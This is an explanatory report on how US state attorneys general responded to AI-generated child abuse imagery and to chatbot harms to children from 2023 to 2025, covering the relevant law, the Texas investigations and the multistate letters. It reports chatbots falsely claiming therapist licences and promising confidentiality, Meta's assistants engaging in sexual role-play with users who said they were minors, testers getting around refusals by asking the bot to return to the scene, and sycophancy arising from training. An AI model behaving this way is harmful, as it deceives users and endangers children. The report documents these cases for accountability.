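# US state attorneys general and AI chatbot child safety, 2023 to 2025

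## The 2023 letter to Congress on AI-generated abuse images

Each US state and territory, and the District of Columbia, has an attorney general, a chief legal officer who can investigate companies and sue them under that jurisdiction's laws. In September 2023, 54 of these officials wrote to Congress about AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Over the next two years, they turned from image generators to chatbots. Texas opened investigations of Character.AI and of Meta's AI Studio, and the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the heads of leading AI companies a warning from 44 attorneys general. In 2026, several states went to court.

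### What an attorney general can do

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. In the others, the governor or the legislature chooses, except in Tennessee, where the state supreme court does. The office defends the state in lawsuits, advises state agencies and brings cases on the public's behalf. In most states, local district attorneys bring most criminal cases. Federal criminal law is enforced by federal prosecutors, who work for the US Department of Justice, and a state attorney general cannot charge anyone with a federal crime.

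State attorneys general usually use consumer protection law against companies. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, written broadly enough that an attorney general can apply one from the 1970s to a product that did not exist then. The tests vary by state, but a practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, such as whether an app is safe for a 12-year-old. It is generally unfair if it causes serious harm that customers could not reasonably have avoided. An attorney general who wins in court can typically get an order to stop the practice, a penalty for each violation and, in many states, money back for customers. Many cases end earlier in a settlement, with the company paying and agreeing to make changes.

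Before suing, an attorney general can usually issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and requires a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give sworn testimony. The company can ask a judge to narrow the demand or throw it out. If the company ignores it, the attorney general can ask a judge to enforce it. Attorneys general use these demands to find out whether someone broke the law, so receiving one does not prove that the company did.

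Attorneys general often act together, and the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which describes itself as their nonpartisan national forum, circulates joint letters for them to sign and sends them out. These multistate letters are not binding. Each attorney general enforces only the law of one state, and 54 of them signing together gain no power that they lack individually. A company that receives such a letter still has reason to read it closely, because any signer could follow it with a civil investigative demand or a lawsuit, but Congress does not face that risk.

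### What the letter asked for

Four attorneys general sponsored the letter of 5 September 2023: Republicans Lynn Fitch of Mississippi and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, and Democrats Josh Stein of North Carolina and Ellen Rosenblum of Oregon. The attorneys general of all 50 states signed it, along with those of the District of Columbia, the Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The letter concerned child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that many courts and the Justice Department now prefer to "child pornography", the term used in federal statutes.

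The attorneys general distinguished three kinds of AI-generated CSAM, which Southern Maryland News Net's *Attorney General Brown Urges Congress to Study AI* (2023) gives in neutral terms:

- a real child who has not suffered physical abuse, whose likeness someone has altered to depict it;
- a real child who has suffered abuse, recreated in further depictions of abuse;
- a fictitious child in a depiction of abuse.

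Harm is hardest to show when the child in an image is fictitious, because the picture contains no real child to be hurt. The attorneys general gave four reasons for thinking that such images still do harm. The images often derive from photographs of real child victims. Even when the source photographs are innocent, the result may resemble a real child, which endangers that child and distresses the parents. Images that resemble nobody still support the market for exploitation, in the signers' view, by normalising abuse and feeding the appetites of people who seek such material. The images are also quick and easy to make with widely available tools, which mainly increases the other three harms.

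The attorneys general then asked Congress to set up an expert commission on how AI can be used to exploit children, and to keep it working indefinitely because the technology keeps changing. They wanted Congress to act once the commission had made recommendations, for instance by explicitly extending the existing restrictions on CSAM to AI-generated material. This sequence is rather slow, given that they wrote in the same letter that "the proverbial walls of the city have already been breached".

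The evidence behind the letter was thin. Its footnotes cite almost only news reports, and the official count of AI-related reports for 2023, which came later, was small. According to an August 2026 article in the journal of the National Association of Attorneys General, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national tip line for online child exploitation, received about 36.2 million reports in 2023. Some 4,700 of them, or about one in 7,700, involved generative AI. By 2025 the AI-related reports had reached 400,000, and NCMEC considered more than 182,000 of them actionable.

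The signers warned early and were right that the problem would grow, but the size of the increase in reports is harder to interpret. A report can concern a finished synthetic image, a typed request, or an attempt to upload a known abuse image to an AI product. AI companies have also begun to report far more, which must account for some of the increase. OpenAI, for example, sent roughly 80 times as many tips in one period of 2025 as in the same period of 2024.

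In 2023 the attorneys general were worried about criminals using AI to make pictures, imitate voices and work out where a person was. Their letter did not mention chatbots, and they did not yet raise the risk that a product might itself harm a child talking to it.

### Whether the law had a gap

In their second request, the attorneys general assumed that existing law did not clearly cover AI-generated material. Federal law already clearly covered most of it, and Congress could do little to extend the law to the rest.

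American law punishes sexual images of children under both obscenity law and child pornography law. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Child pornography law requires no finding of obscenity. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Circuit Judge Lee (2026) traced how the Supreme Court distinguished the two. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it let states ban the distribution of child pornography, whether obscene or not, because a real child suffers when it is made and again when it circulates. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it extended that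 reasoning to possession at home.

In 1996 Congress went further and banned images that merely appear to show a minor, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that the justification in *Ferber* does not apply when no child took part in making a picture. The decision protects sexual imagery of fictitious minors that is not obscene, but it does not protect distributing obscene imagery. It also left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of real children, which nobody in the case had challenged.

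A year later Congress tried again with the PROTECT Act. Its section on obscenity, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess an obscene depiction of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The section expressly covers computer-generated images and applies even if the minor depicted does not exist.

In September 2023, federal prosecutors already had a statute for each kind of image in the letter. The child pornography laws covered altered or recreated pictures of real children, and section 1466A covered pictures of fictitious children if a jury found them obscene. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, reached a similar conclusion when it compared five countries. It called the US federal laws relatively robust but said they had a gap for purely fictitious children.

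Federal prosecutors lacked a record of cases in 2023. The Office of Congressman Nick Langworthy's *Congressman Langworthy Introduces Legislation to Combat the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treated the small number of prosecutions as a reason to doubt the legal framework. That inference looks weak because the technology was new and the statute was twenty years old. A month after the press release, a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, on four counts under section 1466A, with a maximum of 70 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. By October, The Star's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* (2024) could list several federal cases.

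### What the courts said about wholly synthetic images

Anderegg's case became the test of how far section 1466A reaches. The government alleges that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of minors and sent such material to a minor on Instagram. It concedes that none of the images behind the charges depicts an actual child. The district judge let the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor go ahead but dismissed the possession charge, ruling that *Stanley* protects obscene material at home. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed the dismissal.

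In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (full opinion at LAW.co, 2026), the government made four arguments for treating synthetic images like real ones: offenders could use them to groom children, they might normalise abuse, banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and as the two become indistinguishable, it becomes very difficult to prove that a picture shows a real child. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. The Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The judges looked at some of the research and called it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9 percent of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. An earlier report from the same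 commission concluded that viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences.

The letter's third reason, about normalising abuse and feeding appetites, is therefore the weakest in court, because the Supreme Court rejected nearly the same argument in 2002. The point about source photographs is stronger. Lee wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, noting that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If demand for synthetic pictures raises demand for real ones to train on, the reasoning of *Osborne* might apply after all. The government had not made this argument, and the record contained too little evidence to decide it. Resemblance to a real child matters because the child pornography laws apply to pictures of identifiable children, who are not fictitious. On speed and ease, Justice Thomas suggested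 in 2002 that the government might one day have grounds to regulate some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prosecute the unlawful ones. The concurring judges thought that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point.

A second trial court has already marked an outer limit. In *United States v. Yener*, decided in January 2026, the defendant relied on the Anderegg ruling, but investigators had found the material in a diner, where he was carrying his phone, and in a storage unit. As the National Association of Attorneys General recounts, the court held that *Stanley* protects the home and that a phone outside it does not count as one. Taken together, these cases leave federal law in roughly this position:

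| Image | Making or sharing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable real child, altered or recreated | Crime | Crime |
| Fictitious child, obscene | Crime under section 1466A | Protected in the Seventh Circuit |
| Fictitious child, not obscene | Protected since 2002 | Protected since 2002 |

The First Amendment protects these categories, so Congress cannot remove the protection by adding the words "AI-generated" to a statute. That would take a Supreme Court ruling or better evidence from the government. The concurring judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls on the Court to clarify the law.

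The gap did exist in state law. Each state has its own criminal code, and some codes were written for images made by photographing a child. In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled in the case of a young teenager accused of using an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of three classmates. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025) reports the court's holding that state law had not covered such pictures until the legislature amended it. The pictures were of real, identifiable children, the least controversial category in the letter. But changing the federal statute would not have helped Colorado's prosecutors, who enforce Colorado's code, so on this point the attorneys general had a stronger case for action by their own legislatures than by Congress.

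### The commission bill

The request for a commission led to a bill in Congress, H.R. 8005, which Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, introduced on 15 April 2024 with 11 cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act of 2024* (2024) would have created a commission of 13 unpaid members, seven chosen by the Speaker of the House and two by each of the other three party leaders in Congress. The commission would have studied how offenders use AI, identified any statute, constitutional provision or court decision that impedes prosecution, and recommended changes, including constitutional amendments. This mandate was better targeted than the letter's second request because it would have had the commission examine *Free Speech Coalition*.

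In other respects, the bill fell short of what the attorneys general had wanted. The letter had asked for a standing body, but the commission would have had two years to produce a final report and would have dissolved 60 days after submitting it. The bill also barred federal, state and local government employees from membership, so no serving attorney general or prosecutor could have joined.

Fitch, Stein and colleagues (2024) nevertheless endorsed it in a letter to Langworthy on 10 June 2024. They said they were pleased that Congress had heard their request, and compared AI to a knife or a hammer, which can be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. They still saw the problem as the user's fault. The National Association of Attorneys General counted 44 signers, ten fewer than the year before. Nine states dropped out: Alabama, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Texas, West Virginia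 and Wisconsin.

The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and stayed there. LegiScan's *Votes* lists no roll call on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The laws that passed

Congress did pass two related laws. The REPORT Act of 2024 widened the duty of online services, including AI companies, to report suspected child exploitation to NCMEC. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to share, or threaten to share, intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not cover images of fictitious children. It also gave platforms 48 hours to remove a nonconsensual intimate image after a verified request from the victim.

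Two further bills were still pending in August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025* (2025) would remove a defence in the child pornography statute for defendants who can show that no actual minor took part in producing the image. It comes closest to what the 2023 letter asked for, but for images that are not obscene it would presumably meet the same objection that defeated the 1996 law. The ENFORCE Act is more modest. According to Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit that supports it, the bill would treat obscene AI-generated material like other CSAM for pre-trial detention, sex offender registration, supervision after release and time limits for prosecution. Congress can make these changes without the Supreme Court having to reconsider any earlier ruling.

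The states moved faster. Davis (2026), in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*, reported that 28 states had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM as of January 2026, citing MultiState, a firm that tracks state AI laws. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present* counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes that month, but this total combines laws about children with laws about adults, and only 18 states had passed both. AI-generated CSAM can still be illegal in states outside the 28, because older state laws may cover some of it and federal law applies everywhere.

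WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that many of the new state laws apply whether or not a real child was involved. Those that cover non-obscene pictures of fictitious children are open to the challenge that succeeded in 2002, because the First Amendment binds states as well as Congress.

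## The Texas investigations of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio

Texas signed the 2023 letter to Congress but not the June 2024 follow-up. That month its attorney general, the Republican Ken Paxton, set up a team to enforce privacy law against technology companies. He later opened two investigations under existing Texas laws that covered chatbots, one in December 2024 about children's data and one in August 2025 about chatbots that pose as therapists.

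### Services for making and talking to personas

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Users create and publish chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. To create a character, a user writes a persona (a name and a description of how the character should behave), and the company's language model produces the replies. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) mentions celebrities, children's cartoon characters, psychologists and doctors among the personas on offer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives figures from company records that Kentucky's attorney general cites in a lawsuit. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared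 age under 18.

Like Character.AI, Meta AI Studio lets people make AI characters, which they can share on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta opened it to US users in July 2024. A child has to seek out Character.AI, but Meta's characters are in apps that many teenagers already use.

### The first investigation: children's data

On 12 December 2024 Paxton announced that he was investigating Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, over their privacy and safety practices for minors. Days earlier, two Texas families had sued Character.AI and its financial backer, Google, alleging that characters on the platform had sexually and emotionally abused their school-aged children and encouraged self-harm and violence, Futurism reported. After one teenager's parents restricted his screen time, a chatbot allegedly suggested that he could kill them, according to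 Ticong (2025), in *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools ‘Disguised as Therapy’*. In 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits brought by families, Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

Paxton cited two state laws, both new that year. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act prohibits digital services from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission. According to the Texas Attorney General's summary, it also requires companies to give parents tools to control the privacy settings on a child's account. Paxton sought $10,000 per violation when he sued TikTok under the Act in October 2024.

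The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) protects adults as well as children. Companies must tell people what personal data they collect and get consent before using sensitive data, which includes data from a child they know to be under 13. The penalty is up to $7,500 per violation, but only if the company fails to fix the problem after a warning.

According to Paxton, the protections of both laws "extend to how minors interact with AI products". This is easy to accept for the TDPSA, which applies to personal data however a company gathers it. It is less clear for the SCOPE Act, which covers only services, such as Instagram or Discord, where users can interact socially with each other, set up a profile and post content that others can see. Character.AI has profiles and published characters, but its users mostly talk to a machine, and the company could argue that this is not social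 interaction between users.

The families had complained about what chatbots said to their children, but the provisions Paxton cited concern data and parental settings. A company could comply with all of them and still run a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

### What the courts blocked

One part of the SCOPE Act came close to covering the families' complaint. It would have required services to monitor what minors could see and filter out material that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or grooming, among other things. A federal judge blocked that requirement on 30 August 2024, two days before the Act took effect, so Paxton could not have used it in December.

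On 24 July 2026 a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the injunction that two technology trade associations had won against the filtering duty. Mealey's' *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026) reports that the panel found the duty preempted, or overridden, by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. In a companion case, a student group had won a broader injunction in February 2025 that also covered limits on advertising to minors. The panel threw out that injunction because the group and its fellow plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Texas can therefore enforce the advertising limits again, at least until someone with standing challenges them.

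NetChoice, one of the trade associations, called the filtering duty the law's "central censorship requirement". Paxton's investigation did not depend on that duty. Courts never blocked the rules on data sharing and parental tools, and those rules applied to Character.AI regardless of the outcome of the appeal.

The company replied in December 2024 that it took safety very seriously, welcomed working with regulators and was already launching some of the features Paxton had mentioned, including parental controls. It also promised a separate model for teenagers. It said the parental controls would give parents "insight into their child's experience", which sounds more like a report on usage than the control over privacy settings that the SCOPE Act requires.

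### The healthcare AI settlement

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law, gave Paxton a way to challenge what an AI product tells people. He had already used it in September 2024 against a healthcare company that sells generative AI, and obtained a settlement that he called the first of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

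The company was Pieces Technologies of Dallas, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known risks.

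The Pieces settlement set no binding precedent, but it showed that Texas could police claims about AI without a law specific to AI. It was also an easier case than those that followed, because Pieces itself wrote a numerical claim for hospitals, which employ people able to check it. When a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it is a licensed psychologist, it is much less clear who made the claim or whether anyone was supposed to believe it.

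### The second investigation: chatbots posing as therapists

On 18 August 2025, four days after Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, Paxton announced an investigation of AI chatbot platforms "including Meta AI Studio and Character.AI". He sent the companies civil investigative demands. This time he relied on consumer protection law. He mentioned the SCOPE Act only when noting that the earlier investigation of Character.AI was still open.

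The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) alleges that chatbots impersonate licensed mental health professionals and invent qualifications. It also alleges that they promise confidentiality even though the companies' terms of service allow conversations to be "logged, tracked, and exploited for targeted advertising and algorithmic development".

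The announcement quotes no conversation, but others had found examples. The news site 404 Media reported in April 2025 that chatbots from both companies claimed to be licensed professionals. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a therapist character on Character.AI. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the character as saying: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

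Both statements are false. No chatbot holds a therapist's licence, and Texas law lists claiming a status or approval that one lacks as a deceptive act. The companies' own documents show that the conversations are not confidential. Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims* found that Meta's privacy policy allows it to collect prompts and feedback to improve its AI, and that Character.AI's allows it to use personal information for advertising. Character.AI also discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions, according to Jones. These disclosures help the companies against a charge of hiding what they do with data, but they make it very hard to defend a character's promise that nobody else will see the conversation.

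### Who made the claim

Neither company offered an official therapist. SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025) notes that a user had created the Character.AI persona called "Psychologist". Character.AI stressed in its reply that "user-created Characters" were fictional and meant for entertainment. If a user's description calls the character a licensed psychologist with 20 years of experience, the company can argue that the user made the false claim and that Section 230 protects the company.

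That argument is weaker when the user supplied only a name, because the company's model then composes the rest during the conversation, including any promise of confidentiality or claim to hold a licence. Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, and it is difficult to say who that is when no user wrote the statement and nobody at the company approved it.

Texas could also base a case on a company's own conduct. Character.AI ran the service and let people find these characters. After the April report, both companies had reason to know that some of their chatbots were claiming licences. A company that keeps offering such a character has arguably engaged in a deceptive practice itself, whoever wrote the persona. Whether it has depends on the facts, and the answers to Paxton's demands could be important evidence of what the companies knew and how they promoted therapist characters.

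### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Both companies' main defence was that they warn users. Character.AI pointed to "prominent disclaimers in every chat" that a character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Ticong reports that the company adds more warnings when a character's name includes a word such as "therapist" or "doctor". Meta replied that it clearly labels its AIs, adds a disclaimer that the responses come from AI, not people, and designs the AIs to direct users to qualified professionals when appropriate.

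For an adult, these warnings largely answer the first accusation, because somebody who has just read that a character is fictional has little reason to rely on the licence it claims to hold. The warnings do much less to correct false promises of confidentiality. Meta's label states that the user is talking to software, but software can keep a conversation private, so the label does not contradict the promise. Character.AI's warning technically applies to the promise, as it does to everything the character says, but a user typing in real worries would still have to work out that the promised privacy is fictional too.

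Disclaimers are an even weaker defence when the users are children. In cases that the attorney general brings, Texas law directs courts to follow federal interpretations of deception where possible. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, a disclaimer does not necessarily cure a misleading claim, and practices aimed at children are judged by how an ordinary child would understand them. An ordinary 13-year-old may well not take seriously a warning that appears in every chat, especially if the character, when asked directly, insists that it is a real therapist.

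Both companies said that their services were not designed for anyone under 13, but this age limit allows users aged 13 to 17 and depends largely on the birthdate a user enters. Later in 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which it called an extraordinary step and more conservative than what its peers did. A coalition of other states has since objected that the restriction applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and that any owner could reverse it.

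### What came of the investigations

By early December 2026, Paxton had announced no findings, settlement or lawsuit from his investigations of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In October, other states told a court that Kentucky's attorney general was still the only one to have sued Character.AI. Companies' answers to civil investigative demands are usually not public, so the Texas investigations may still be active, or Paxton may have quietly dropped them.

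Paxton has been willing to sue technology companies. In May 2026 he sued Discord, one of the 15 companies in the 2024 investigation, under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and asked the court to order age verification under the SCOPE Act. The Texas Tribune (2026) described this as part of a flurry of lawsuits just before his runoff for the Republican Senate nomination. The Discord case may have grown out of the 2024 investigation, but it concerns predators on a messaging app. The day before he sued Discord, he sued Meta and WhatsApp, alleging that they tell users their messages are private when Meta can read them. This resembles his complaint about therapist chatbots, but Texas has the advantage here that the company itself made the promise. He also sued OpenAI in 2026.

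Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' chats. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats included conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale. Texas was not on the list that Giella published.

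Character.AI named a winning bidder for its platform on 2 December, with a bid of more than $32 million, and said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The states had warned in October that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults, and an exclusion based on recorded age would not protect those children's chats.

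## The 2025 letters to Meta and other chatbot companies

Paxton ran his investigations alone, but Texas also joined 27 other states in a May 2025 letter to Meta about chatbots and sexual role-play. Larger groups of attorneys general wrote to companies across the industry in August and December. They requested the least in the August letter, which had the most signers.

| | May | August | December |
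|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 May 2025 | 25 August 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
| Signers | 28 | 44 | 42 |
| Sent to | Meta | 13 named addressees | The same 13 |
| Main evidence | A newspaper's tests of Meta's chatbots | Meta's internal chatbot rules | News reports, an advocacy group's test, AI research |
| Laws named | None | None | Civil and criminal laws of several states |
| Request | Answers to six questions | Put child safety first | Sixteen safeguards |
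| Deadline | 10 June 2025 | None | 16 January 2026 |

### The May letter and the tests behind it

The May letter relies on The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Over several months, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, and with personas made by users. Some test accounts were registered as belonging to 13-year-olds. Both kinds of chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and some personas posed as children for adult users. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

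Former and current staff told the newspaper that Meta had deliberately loosened its rules. After its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the chatbot team was too cautious, the company made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Employees warned that this would expose minors to such content. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards and called the tested use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical".

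Meta's objection about frequency was fair, because a few hundred conversations with determined testers do not show how many teenagers had similar ones. But a chatbot that has been told its user is 13 should refuse even if the user persists. An employee had also written internally that Meta AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" after a user said they were 13.

The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) led the letter, and all 28 signatures came from Republican offices. Of its 26 footnotes, 24 cite two articles in the Journal. The signers asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, and whether such role-play was still available at all, to users under 18, or with personas presented as minors. They also asked whether Meta intended to stop offering it to users under 18 and with those personas.

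The signers named no statute, although one of their complaints resembles a deception claim. Meta had assured parents that its AI was suitable for all ages, and its guide for parents did not mention romantic role-play. The signers did not mention that Meta had already blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI by the time the Journal published. The newspaper's last tests found that the assistant still often allowed romantic role-play when a user merely stated that they were underage, so it was reasonable to ask what remained available.

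Meta does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. The Calhoun Journal, a local news site in Alabama, reported that the company had not yet done so, and the attorneys general mentioned no answer when they referred back to the letter in August. Meta may have replied privately.

### What Reuters found in Meta's rules

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had also reported the Journal's tests, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters report, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

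Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example of an acceptable reply praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in August, but declined to release the revised rules. In May, 28 states had asked Meta whether it would stop romantic role-play with minors, but its written rules still permitted such role-play more than two months later.

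### The August letter

Eleven days after the Reuters story, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the letter from 44 attorneys general. This one was bipartisan, led by Republicans from Tennessee and South Carolina and Democrats from Illinois and North Carolina. It names 13 addressees but only 12 companies, because it lists both Luka and Replika, and Luka makes Replika. Published counts vary. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* gives 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs demanding Big Tech end predatory* (2025) gives 12, leaving out the owner of Character.AI.

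The signers began with Meta, writing that it had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The quotation marks are misleading, because the words are Reuters' summary of the passages that Meta removed, and the age comes from the separate example about a compliment. The signers should have quoted Meta's document directly, but its wording was hardly better, so the error does not weaken their complaint much.

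The attorneys general also wrote that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". They argued that companies are the first line of defence because they see data about users' conversations before anyone else. They added that companies profit from children's use of their products and have legal obligations to children as consumers. The signers also admitted that regulators had been too slow to act on social media and promised not to repeat the mistake.

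The comparison with a person is morally persuasive, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which prosecutors cannot easily attribute to a chatbot. They would have to show that people at the company had that state of mind, or the state would have to rely on civil law. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that a company that produces troubling material itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it, but that the legal questions were not yet settled.

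The attorneys general said that the reported conduct appeared to violate their states' criminal laws, but they did not cite any. They also did not request a particular safeguard or set a deadline for a reply. The association's press release acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions. A company could therefore agree with the whole letter without changing anything, and Replika's spokesperson came close to doing so, calling the conduct "indefensible on any AI platform" and pointing out that Replika was for adults only.

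The letter ends by warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." "Knowingly" sets a higher bar than the law usually does, since attorneys general can generally prove an unfair or deceptive practice without showing that the company knew it was breaking the law or meant to hurt anyone. The word fits the Meta case, where staff had approved written rules. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti likewise distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, from executives who adopt guidelines that permit the behaviour. Few other cases will include written rules like Meta's, but the letter may still help to prove knowledge later, since its recipients can no longer easily say that nobody had warned them.

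Texas, Alabama, Kansas and Montana signed the May letter but not the August one. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton does not seem to have explained why he didn't sign. He had sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI a week earlier, and the letter would have added little to them. Texas did not sign the December letter either.

### The December letter and the ParentsTogether test

The third letter is much closer to a legal document. Attorneys general from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led it, and Iowa's was among the 42 signers (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). California, where 11 of the 13 addressees have their offices, signed the August letter but not this one.

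Its subject is also wider than child safety. The signers listed deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis and other harms that news reports had linked to chatbots. Two of the six people whose deaths they listed were minors. Nine of their ten examples of conversations with children came from one test of Character.AI. The signers introduced the examples as conversations "that parents have publicly reported", but the users in that test were adult researchers posing as children.

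ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes the test, which the group ran with Heat Initiative, another advocacy group. The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They registered each account with the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13, the service's minimum age. For each child, they chose ten chatbots likely to appeal to that child, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 chatbots for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations with the 26 that offered ideas of their own and asked questions.

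In about 50 hours the researchers logged 669 harmful responses, or one every four and a half minutes:

- 296 of grooming or sexual exploitation
- 173 of emotional manipulation
- 98 of violence or harm to the user or others
- 58 involving mental health risks, including advice on hiding untaken medication from parents
- 44 of racism or hate speech

The safeguards failed repeatedly in these tests, even when Character.AI had the user's age from both the account and the conversation. But the figures do not measure how often an ordinary teenager would meet such a response. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, dropped the less responsive chatbots after the first round, and counted each harmful reply separately, so one bad conversation could add dozens to the total. They also did not report how many replies were harmless. They published the transcripts, which are better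 evidence than the rate.

The researchers also made a chatbot, which went live immediately, apparently without a safety review. Character.AI had begun offering parents a weekly activity report, but the teenager had to find the option and add the parent's email address.

### Sycophancy and "delusional" output

The December signers argued that one cause of these harms is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong. Putting approval ahead of truth or the user's good in this way is called sycophancy. Training on thumbs-up clicks may make it worse, because users reward what pleases them at the time and rarely return to report that the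 advice was bad.

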